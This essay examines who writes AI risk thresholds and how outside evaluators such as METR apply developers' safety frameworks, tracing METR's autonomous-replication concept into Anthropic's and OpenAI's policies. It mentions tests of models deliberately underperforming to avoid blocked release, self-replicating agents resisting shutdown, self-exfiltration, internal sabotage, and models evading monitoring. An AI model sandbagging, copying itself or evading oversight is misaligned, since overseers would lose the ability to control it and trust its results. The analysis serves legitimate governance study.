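# Who defines safe and risky AI, and what outside evaluators do with definitions they did not write

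## What a risk definition is and how an outside evaluator uses one

In AI safety, a risk definition states which harms from an AI system count as severe and how capable a system must be before its developer has to respond. Many of the definitions in use come from developers' own safety frameworks, which are published policies that name the capabilities a company treats as dangerous and describe what it will do when a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs new safeguards or must stay unreleased.

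An outside evaluator is a private or governmental organisation, separate from the developer, that assesses the developer's models or practices. Outside evaluators often test models against thresholds that the developer wrote. A finding that a model is below such a threshold depends on how the model performed, which the evaluator can observe, and on how the developer defined the threshold.

A risk taxonomy sorts the harms an AI system might cause into named categories. The term can refer to a list of harmful content or to a set of capability thresholds for severe risk. A content list sorts the things a model might write, so a reviewer or an automatic filter can apply it to one answer at a time. The developer Cohere has a framework closer to this kind, and METR records Cohere's categories as malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs, such as insecure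 code or text that results in illegal discrimination. A capability threshold applies to the model as a whole and concerns what somebody could achieve with it, perhaps over hundreds of exchanges, none of which need look objectionable alone. A model might also produce a great deal of abuse and still be useless to someone trying to make a weapon. Some companies mix the two kinds. NVIDIA, for example, lists unlawful discrimination at scale beside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

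### From a category of harm to a decision

Four links connect a worry about AI to a decision about a particular model: a category of harm, a threat model, a capability threshold, and an operational test.

The developer chooses the risk categories. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the industry's reasons for its choices. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper says frameworks are most useful for a risk when AI adds to what existing tools allow, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen at once or be irreversible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets similar conditions for fully tracking a capability. It adds that the capability must be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build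 or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm. Capabilities that don't meet these conditions can go on a separate research list, where they have no threshold of their own. In 2025 that list included a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to help with nuclear or radiological threats.

How much harm counts as severe is also a choice, and one company can choose different thresholds in different documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident.

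A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm with an AI system, and by what steps. Analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask how a model could contribute, or they may start from what models can do and project how somebody might misuse it. Either way, they narrow the concern to a specific case, because different cases call for different tests. For example, testing whether a model could help people of low or moderate skill make a known chemical weapon is different from testing whether it could help experts develop a novel biological weapon. Outsiders have considerable influence at this stage. The Frontier Model Forum describes threat modelling as work spread across developers, independent researchers and specialists in fields such as biosecurity. But the company can still keep approval internal, as at OpenAI, where the Safety Advisory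 Group, made up of the company's own leaders, approves threat models.

The capability threshold sets how capable a model must be for the threat model to apply. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The threshold is based on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system compared with the tools they would otherwise have. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background but puts no number on "meaningful", so evaluators cannot run the threshold as a test as written.

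An operational test therefore stands in for the threshold. It consists of a concrete task, a scoring rule and a pass mark. The developer's own staff usually write or adopt these tests, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) warns that they vary widely in the strength of the evidence they provide. OpenAI calls its routine evaluations proxies. It sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold, then weighs those scores together with expert probing and outside evaluations to reach what it calls "a holistic judgment". It has sometimes counted a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule the possibility out. The developer thus keeps some discretion over the verdict even after seeing the scores.

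The last step is the decision about safeguards or release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the outcome. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Roughly, this means the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged that Astra met it. Two weeks before the announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework that contains the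 threshold.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a developer fears that a model could break into a company's network without help, and an evaluator has the model attempt that task 20 times. It succeeds 6 times. The same result puts the model below the developer's threshold if the rule requires success in at least half of the attempts, and above it if the rule requires only one success.

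The two rules suit different threat models. An intruder who would be caught after one failure has a 30% chance of getting in. An intruder who can try ten times has a 97% chance of getting in at least once, if the attempts are independent. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a low success rate may still matter if the attacker can afford repeated attempts. A 50% pass mark therefore depends on an assumption about the attacker, and a reader who sees only "below threshold" cannot tell what that assumption was.

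Counting any success has its own problem, because the verdict then depends on how many attempts the evaluator makes. A model with a true success rate of 2% has about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a 98% chance in 200. A developer who adopts this rule also has to specify the number of attempts, or two careful evaluators may reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

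Twenty attempts is also a small sample. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's federal innovation department, recommends reporting a confidence interval with almost every result. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. The same kind of calculation for 6 successes in 20 gives a range of roughly 15% to 52%. Even under the 50% rule, the evaluator cannot quite rule out a true success rate above the threshold, because the range extends slightly past 50%. A developer who treated a model as over the threshold unless the evidence ruled that out might therefore classify this one as over, based on the same 6 successes.

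### The evaluators

The field is small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that lobbies for independent verification of AI companies, estimated that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit best known for measuring the length of tasks AI models can complete, and it introduced the idea of the safety framework. Apollo Research looks for deception and related behaviour. It once tested whether a model would deliberately underperform when high scores might stop its release. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology, including virology. Transluce is an AI research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.

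Governments have their own evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattack skills, and tries to break the safeguards developers put around them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart. In a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, OpenAI said it had given CAISI, then named the US AI Safety Institute, early versions of its o3 model for cyber and biological tests. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the work of CAISI and UK AISI with concrete improvements to the company's systems. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which nine countries and the European Union use to develop common approaches to testing.

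### Measuring, checking and judging

A developer, a government or the public might ask any of these organisations to measure what a model can do, to check whether it meets a developer's threshold, or to judge whether that threshold is right. Each task needs different evidence, and an organisation can do one well without attempting the others.

An evaluator can measure a capability without setting a risk threshold. METR's time horizon, for example, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The result is in minutes or hours, and whether it is alarming is a separate question. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this kind of work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. OpenAI uses the results to supplement the evaluations it runs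 under its own framework.

Outside evaluators who check a developer's work take the risk threshold as given. For example, when OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI ran the experiment itself and invited outsiders to review the methods and results, reasoning that few organisations outside the large developers could repeat work on that scale. The review took several weeks. OpenAI changed the retraining procedure in response to some of the reviewers' recommendations and published its reasons for declining others. In OpenAI's account, the reviewers' task was to assess the methods and evidence, with the High level already fixed.

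The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) allows fairly searching criticism within these limits. A reviewer may ask whether questions about pathogens test the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology, or whether hacking exercises test real attacking skill or a knack for puzzles. An evaluator may also look for weak inferences in a developer's safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Such objections can discredit an operational test, but they don't change the threshold. The Forum describes reviewers of methodology as working "within the developer's framework rather than proposing new approaches". It also provides for evaluators who bring entirely different methods, but they still examine the developer's safety claims, which are specific statements about a model's risk or safeguards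 that evidence could support or refute.

Judging the threshold means asking whether novices are the right people to worry about, whether half of all attempts is the right pass mark, or whether a harm should have to kill thousands before a company tracks it. Test results can help answer these questions but cannot settle them, since the answers depend on how much risk people ought to accept and on whose behalf. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance because the company does not explicitly tie its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm or specify how many thousands of casualties it has in mind. Making that criticism required no access to a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the broader criticism that capability-based criteria are poorly suited to risks that a model's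 performance alone does not reveal.

The dispute over who should define AI risk is mostly about this kind of judgment. OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, both welcome outside measurement and checks, and both consult external experts on which threats to plan for. Neither lists ruling on the threshold itself among the main functions of outside testing. Evaluators also have no settled standard to apply. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the lack of widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable as a persistent problem. The Forum holds that deciding how much risk to accept in return for the benefits of AI requires public debate and "appropriate governance structures", though for now each member company sets its own thresholds.

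## How METR and the developers came to use the same terms

METR tests models against thresholds that developers wrote, but it advised on at least one of those thresholds and helped invent the kind of document they appear in. This influence is fairly easy to trace because Anthropic credited METR and kept a public log of its own later changes. Developers also influenced METR. Between 2023 and 2026, they demoted or dropped the danger that METR had studied first, and METR's published lists changed with them.

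### Responsible scaling before the first policy

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center. METR's news page gives 19 September 2023 as the date of the plan to leave the centre and 4 December as the date of the new name, so documents from that autumn use the name ARC Evals.

The team's early research concerned "autonomous replication and adaptation". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses the term for the capacity of an agent built on a language model to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to problems it meets in the real world. The team worried that such an agent could act as a very flexible computer worm. A terrorist group or hostile state could release it, and it could spread by tricking people as well as by exploiting software flaws. It might grow to millions of copies, and with even a few human helpers it might be impractical to shut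 down. METR argued that a developer whose model could do this would need very good security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Otherwise a thief could release a copy, or the model might copy itself to computers outside the developer's control.

Several AI companies shared METR's concern. They had already promised the White House that they would test their systems for "self-replication", which METR treated as another name for the same thing.

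METR's broader proposal was the responsible scaling policy. A developer would state in advance what level of capability its current protections could handle, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR wanted such a policy to have five parts:

- limits, meaning the observations that would make further scaling unsafe;
- protections against catastrophic risk;
- evaluation procedures that catch early warning signs;
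- a response, including readiness to pause;
- accountability, including room for outside criticism and safeguards against hasty rewriting.

Part of the policy's appeal was that people who disagreed about the danger of AI could all support it, since a pause would depend on what the tests found. METR added that the evaluations had to be accurate enough, which is a demanding condition because people who disagree about the danger may also disagree about which test would reveal it.

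METR hoped that companies would try policies quickly, that third parties would compare and criticise them, and that regulators would later draw on the experience while probably asking for more. It did not expect that voluntary promises would contain the risk. In October 2023 it edited the post after some readers worried that it was offering these policies as a substitute for regulation.

### What Anthropic took from METR

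Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post appeared, but Anthropic's announcement of the policy credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its approach. In the policy itself, Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". METR credited Christiano with much of the framework's design. The policy also names as an influence the proposals on AI then emerging from governments in the UK, EU and US.

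The two texts are most alike on pausing. METR asked whether a developer was prepared to "pause further capability improvements until protective measures are sufficiently improved". Anthropic committed to pausing scaling or delaying deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures.

Anthropic credits METR with the policy's general design and the part on autonomy, but other parts have different origins. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a ladder of increasingly strict safeguards, on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. For biological weapons, it planned to define threat models and capabilities with biosecurity specialists. Its definition of a catastrophe, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, is close to OpenAI's. One company may have borrowed from the other,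 or both may have chosen similar round numbers independently.

That part set a threshold for requiring ASL-3 safeguards, one level above those Anthropic then had in place. A model would reach it by substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse or by showing "autonomous replication in the lab". Anthropic developed the replication tests in consultation with Christiano and METR. The main text set the pass mark at a "50% aggregate success rate" on a list of tasks. The five placeholder tasks included building a simple worm for undefended machines and adding a small feature to open-source software, and each was meant to take a competent specialist roughly two to eight hours. Under the scoring rules in an appendix, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

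This threshold is much lower than the phrase in the main text suggests. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at every task. If the attempts are independent, its chance of passing any one task is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and its chance of passing at least three of the five is about 77%. A reader who took "50% aggregate success rate" to mean success in half of all attempts would place the same model far below the threshold. Anthropic intended the rule to be cautious because it thought developers could probably quite easily improve a model that succeeds one time in ten, and it wanted a warning before models reached the dangerous level.

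By then Anthropic had worked with the Alignment Research Center to test the autonomous capabilities of a model similar to Claude 2, and had reported that the model was strictly below ASL-3. METR's team therefore advised on the tests for a threshold after helping to produce evidence that a model was below it. Few other groups could have done either job in 2023, but an independent opinion on whether the threshold was in the right place would have had to come from someone else.

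### The replication threshold after 2023

By the middle of 2024 the idea of autonomous replication had spread well beyond Anthropic. That August, METR compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found it in all three. Google DeepMind's version was close to METR's own. A model reached the company's first autonomy level if it could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. OpenAI's version was looser. At its "medium" level a model could carry out a varied chain of actions and obtain resources, such as by starting a rented server or completing a freelance job. Magic, a company that develops coding models, used METR's exact phrase, "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation". In May 2024 the European Union, the United States and 26 other countries signed a ministerial statement in Seoul that discussed autonomous replication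 among severe risks.

METR's excerpts show that these developers shared a concern, but not how Google DeepMind or OpenAI came to hold it. It could have come from the earlier White House promise, independently of METR's proposal.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October, made replication part of a "checkpoint" for autonomous capabilities in general. A model that met the first policy's threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards, whereas a model that reached the new checkpoint would only prompt further testing and faster preparation. The checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, the same length as the tasks of 2023.

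Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted "some threshold" in place while it developed a better sense of the threats, and that it now believed these capabilities did not require ASL-3 at the levels it had first considered. A more capable replicating system could still be dangerous, and Anthropic named autonomous replication as something that might later deserve its own threshold. The same revision added a threshold for automated AI research.

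Anthropic also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, it would argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. An outside evaluator with access to the model could have checked the 2023 rule by running the tasks and counting the passes, but under the 2024 rule it would have to assess Anthropic's argument.

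*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary on the revision, says that apart from a parenthetical mention of replication, the new policy has nothing on scheming, control or self-exfiltration (a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems). This is slightly too strong, because an appendix to the policy describes systems that earn revenue and use it to run copies of themselves in operations that are hard to shut down. Anthropic also expected the new research threshold to require a case about models pursuing misaligned goals. But the critic is right that replication had lost its force, since it no longer made ASL-3 safeguards mandatory.

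Other frameworks moved in the same direction. In METR's March 2025 summary of twelve policies, only the entries for OpenAI and Magic name autonomous replication. In its December 2025 summary, only Magic's does. By then, OpenAI had moved replication to its research list. Google DeepMind's entry no longer included the autonomy level and had a new heading for deceptive alignment, later changed to misalignment. METR condenses each policy to a line, so some companies may still deal with replication under a broader heading, such as "loss of control", which Naver and xAI both list.

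The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds, none of them for replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The last is closest to METR's original worry about AI systems copying themselves across the internet, but its main near-term scenario is sabotage by systems that AI companies use internally. The introduction to the 2024 policy credited METR with introducing the framework, but the 2026 introduction does not.

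### The Seoul commitments

The companies could make these changes because the main international agreement left the choice of thresholds to them. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. As METR quotes the text, signatories promise to assess the risks of their models, to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds. They also promise to say what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, they promise not to develop or deploy the model.

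A signatory therefore had to have thresholds, but it chose which harms they covered and the level at which it would act, so a strict company and a lenient one could both keep the promise. METR noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus on an acceptable level of risk against which to compare them. In the ministerial statement, made in the same city and month, governments discussed autonomous replication as a severe risk, but the passages METR quotes from the companies' commitments do not require a threshold for it. Those passages would not have prevented Anthropic from demoting its threshold five months later.

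The commitments follow much the same sequence as METR's 2023 outline, from limits to protections to a response when protections fall short. METR's ideas may have reached the summit directly or through Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had published detailed policies by then.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index, lists twelve published policies and six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for on-device AI.

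### The "Common Elements" reports

METR's August 2024 comparison was the first in a series called *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It covered three companies and identified eight shared components. METR published another edition in November 2024. The March 2025 edition covered twelve companies, and the December 2025 edition covered the same twelve, with several updated policies. The number of components rose from eight to nine because METR split the conditions for halting work into one component for deployment and another for development.

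These reports describe what companies have written, but the reports' categories look much like the ones METR recommended in 2023. The nine elements fit easily under the original five parts.

| METR's recommended part (2023) | Anthropic's first policy (2023) | METR's common elements, with the number of policies out of twelve (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | ASL-3 applies after a large increase in misuse risk or early signs of replication | Capability thresholds (9) |
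| Protections | Security measures before training, further measures before deployment | Security of model weights (11); deployment mitigations (12) |
| Evaluation | Tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months | Full elicitation of capabilities (7); timing and frequency of tests (9) |
| Response | Pause training if the next level's safeguards are not ready | Conditions for halting deployment (9); conditions for halting development (8) |
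| Accountability | Board approval of changes; publication of results where possible | Accountability (12); updating the policy (12) |

METR's terms resemble the developers' because METR drew its first list from three of their policies, one of which it had helped to shape. In March 2025 it checked whether nine additional policies had the same components. This was a reasonable way to measure how widely those components had spread. It was less suited to finding what the newer policies had in common with one another, because a feature that only they shared would not have appeared as a common element.

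The counts also depend on how METR reads each policy. Between March and December 2025, METR added Cohere to the companies it counts as having deployment mitigations, NVIDIA to those with conditions for halting development, and both NVIDIA and xAI to those with accountability measures. xAI had replaced a draft with a finished policy. But METR's index gives no revision date for the Cohere or NVIDIA documents, so some of the increase may come from a more generous reading of the same text.

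METR's summaries also list the risks each policy covers. The table below shows the number of policies whose entries name each risk. A dash means the risk was not one of the shared ones METR identified in August 2024.

| Risk | August 2024 (3 policies) | March 2025 (12) | December 2025 (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Automated AI research | 3 | 6 | 6 |
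| Autonomous replication | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss of control, deception or misalignment | – | 3 | 3 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | – | 2 | 2 |

The cyberattack row would be one higher in both 2025 columns if it counted Cohere, whose policy covers malware. Either way, agreement is much wider on harms in which a person uses a model as a weapon or a tool than on harms in which the system itself is the source of danger.

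METR adjusted its description accordingly. In August 2024 it had presented replication as one of four capabilities that all three frameworks covered. By March 2025 it listed three threat models as the most common and placed replication among the capabilities that "some, but not all" policies evaluate. By then, only OpenAI among the original three companies still had replication in its entry, and only Magic among the nine newcomers had adopted it.

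### Whether describing common practice makes it the norm

METR says that indexing the policies is not "an endorsement of their substance", and that the sample frameworks it has written are illustrative and "do not represent recommendations". But on the same page, METR offers to help companies that are considering a policy. In its *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a submission to the US government, METR reported that it had advised many of the leading developers on establishing their frameworks. A company that has taken METR's advice, or wants its good opinion, might well treat the list of common elements as a checklist, whatever METR intends.

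If the list did have that effect, companies whose policies lacked some of its elements should have added them. The record from March to December 2025 offers only weak support for this. The strongest example is xAI, whose finished policy included accountability measures and conditions for halting deployment that METR had not found in the draft. But METR no longer counted xAI's policy among those that specify when and how often to test. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds in March and still had none in December. The number of policies that commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities stayed at seven. Nine months is a short time for companies to revise such documents, so this evidence is far from conclusive.

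Replication is stronger evidence that a place on METR's list is not enough to make something a norm. METR had proposed the concept in detail, advised on the first threshold and listed it as common to every framework it examined. Companies abandoned it even though it should have been among the entries most likely to last.

The general structure has fared better, and some of it is now law. METR's December 2025 edition quotes two regulatory texts alongside the company policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Developers still write the thresholds under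 both texts. METR had predicted something like this in 2023, when it described voluntary policies as practice for later rules.

The contribution of METR's list is harder to judge. The quoted passages from the two texts do not mention it, and their drafters could have found the same ideas in the companies' policies or the Seoul commitments. The connection with the Frontier Model Forum is also unclear. The Forum has published its own brief on the components of safety frameworks, and METR's index refers readers to it, but that shows only that METR knew of the Forum's work. A regulator citing the list, or a company saying it had added an element because of the list, would be much better evidence than resemblance.

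Developers also influence one another without METR. Anthropic said in 2024 that its choice of capabilities drew on commissioned research, domain experts, forecasters and conversations with other companies through the Forum. Some of the agreement on biological weapons and cyberattacks may have come from such conversations, which leave few public records.

METR's vocabulary has changed too. Its "limits" of 2023 appeared under "covered threat models" in August 2024 and "capability thresholds" in March 2025. Anthropic had made "Capability Threshold" a formal term in October 2024, and Google DeepMind had used the phrase to describe its own levels before that. The general name for these policies changed from METR's "responsible scaling policy", which Anthropic kept, to "frontier AI safety policy", which is close to the title of the Seoul commitments. The dates are consistent with METR adopting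 the developers' language, but "threshold" is a common enough word that it need not have come from a single source.

METR's likely influence on developers did not always make their policies stricter. In its 2023 post, METR suggested that a cautious developer might reserve the right to keep scaling if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation, had failed. The developer would have to admit openly that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, had a narrower exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. The 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. This version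 is much closer to METR's suggestion, though Anthropic did not cite METR for it.

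## The case for letting developers write the definitions

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments set their own thresholds, and Anthropic defends this as a temporary arrangement. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic writes that its safety recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers and decided which safety arguments were adequate. On this view, until such bodies exist, developers are best placed to write the definitions, and outsiders are most useful for checking their work.

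### Knowledge, secrecy and speed

One argument is that developers know their own systems best. The Frontier Model Forum writes that internal teams have "deep knowledge of their systems and development processes", while outsiders bring independence, specialised skills and a fresh perspective.

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators gives an example of why this knowledge matters. A model's score on a long task depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, tracks its work and lets it retry. In OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that condensed the earlier parts of a long session so that the details the model needed stayed available. An evaluator who didn't know this would have underestimated the model. But a developer can share such knowledge, and OpenAI now gives evaluators specific guidance on getting the best performance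 from its models.

Some thresholds are hard for anyone but the developer to measure. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is equivalent to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. An outsider would need OpenAI's internal records to establish either 2024 baseline, though OpenAI chose these baselines and could have chosen others.

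Developers' knowledge of their models is a stronger reason to let them decide how to measure risk than to let them set the thresholds. A developer may know better than anyone how to get a model to perform, but studying the model does not show how much additional risk of an epidemic people should tolerate. Judging whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work takes biologists, who need not work for the developer.

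A second argument is that some details are dangerous to make public. OpenAI writes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". The Frontier Model Forum warns that documents detailed enough for a reviewer to check a safeguard could also help someone defeat it, and Anthropic lists public safety among its reasons for redacting its risk reports. A public committee that drafted the exact questions and pass marks for a bioweapons test might reveal to an attacker which steps matter most.

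This is a good reason to keep the tests confidential, but it doesn't show that a company should write them. In OpenAI's nuclear example, governments hold the secrets. The Frontier Model Forum itself says outside assessment may be particularly helpful in classified areas, because developers may lack the necessary data or expertise. The thresholds are already public, and most of the sensitive material is in the threat models and operational tests.

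The argument from speed is the most persuasive of the three. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, followed about five weeks later by version 3.1, which clarified wording that readers had found ambiguous, and it had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Few legislatures could correct a definition that quickly. OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) a "living document", and when it revised the framework in 2025, it said that advances in reasoning now let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Anthropic also says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. If a company that builds the models cannot do this, a statute that tried would probably be vague or soon out of date.

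Frequent revision can also mean that a definition was not ready. Two of the four revisions after version 3.0 changed the threshold for AI research speed, which Anthropic says "has proven difficult to operationalize". Being able to correct a bad definition quickly is still better than being stuck with it, as long as the changes make it more accurate.

Separate frameworks also let companies learn from one another. OpenAI says that it drew partly on Meta's framework for its criteria on which capabilities to track, and that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. A single official definition in 2023 would have left less room for this kind of borrowing.

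### How the current frameworks define danger

OpenAI defines two levels of capability for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and a model that has them needs adequate safeguards before release. Critical capabilities could enable a new kind of severe threat "with no ready precedent". A model at this level needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

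Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. These cover much the same concerns as OpenAI's two levels, but the definitions differ in ways that could lead to different verdicts on the same model.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
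| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None stated |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or no one if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | None stated |
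| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, but no world-leading specialist | Designing and deploying a novel weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |

CB-1 covers both making and deploying a weapon, while OpenAI's High level covers only making one. A model that could help a novice produce a known agent but not spread it could therefore reach High without reaching CB-1.

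The thresholds for novel weapons differ more. A model meets OpenAI's Critical definition if it enables an expert to develop a dangerous new agent. To reach CB-2, a model must "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic considers the main barrier. A well-funded team would then no longer have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. A model that made those specialists far more productive but could not replace them might be Critical at OpenAI and below CB-2 at Anthropic.

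The fixed baselines in the table are a cautious choice. If OpenAI measured uplift against the tools available at release, a dangerous model would seem to add little once a rival had released a similar one. Comparing the model with the tools of 2021 prevents this.

The companies differ more on cybersecurity. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. A zero-day is a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. OpenAI is also concerned that such a model could undermine the company's control of every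 other risk if it can escape its test environment or evade monitoring.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no cyber threshold. A model with the hacking ability that OpenAI calls Critical would not meet any of Anthropic's four thresholds through that ability alone, although the ability could add to the risk of sabotage by a misaligned system, which has its own threshold. Anthropic says it addresses other harms through its usage policy and other work. Google DeepMind sets separate thresholds, called critical capability levels, for different kinds of risk, and METR's August 2024 comparison found that these risks included cyberattacks. An outside evaluator who got the same hacking results from models at all three companies would have two definitions to apply at OpenAI and none written for hacking at Anthropic.

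### The work this leaves to outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report describes three functions for outside assessors, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The choices left to the assessor differ for each function.

In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's existing assessment by rerunning tests, reviewing their design, or following the reasoning from results to conclusions. An assessor with limited time might rerun the tests whose results were surprising or close to a threshold. The developer supplies the tests, scoring rules and threshold. The Forum says reruns often turn up problems, such as mistakes in the original test or a model whose answers change with small differences in wording. A reviewer of the reasoning may find that the developer treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

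Assessors have much more freedom over methods in robustness assessments, which the Forum describes as "developed and selected at the discretion of the assessor". They might use techniques from conventional cybersecurity or try to break the model's safeguards as an attacker would.

In supplementation, an outside group provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks, and it may design an entire assessment in a specialised field. This function gives the group the most influence over what a test contains. It is also the least independent, because the group is helping with the developer's own assessment and the Forum says such work is less about evaluating safety claims.

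The developer decides whether to involve outsiders. The Forum says that developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and OpenAI's framework provides for outside capability tests when OpenAI judges that a release warrants them.

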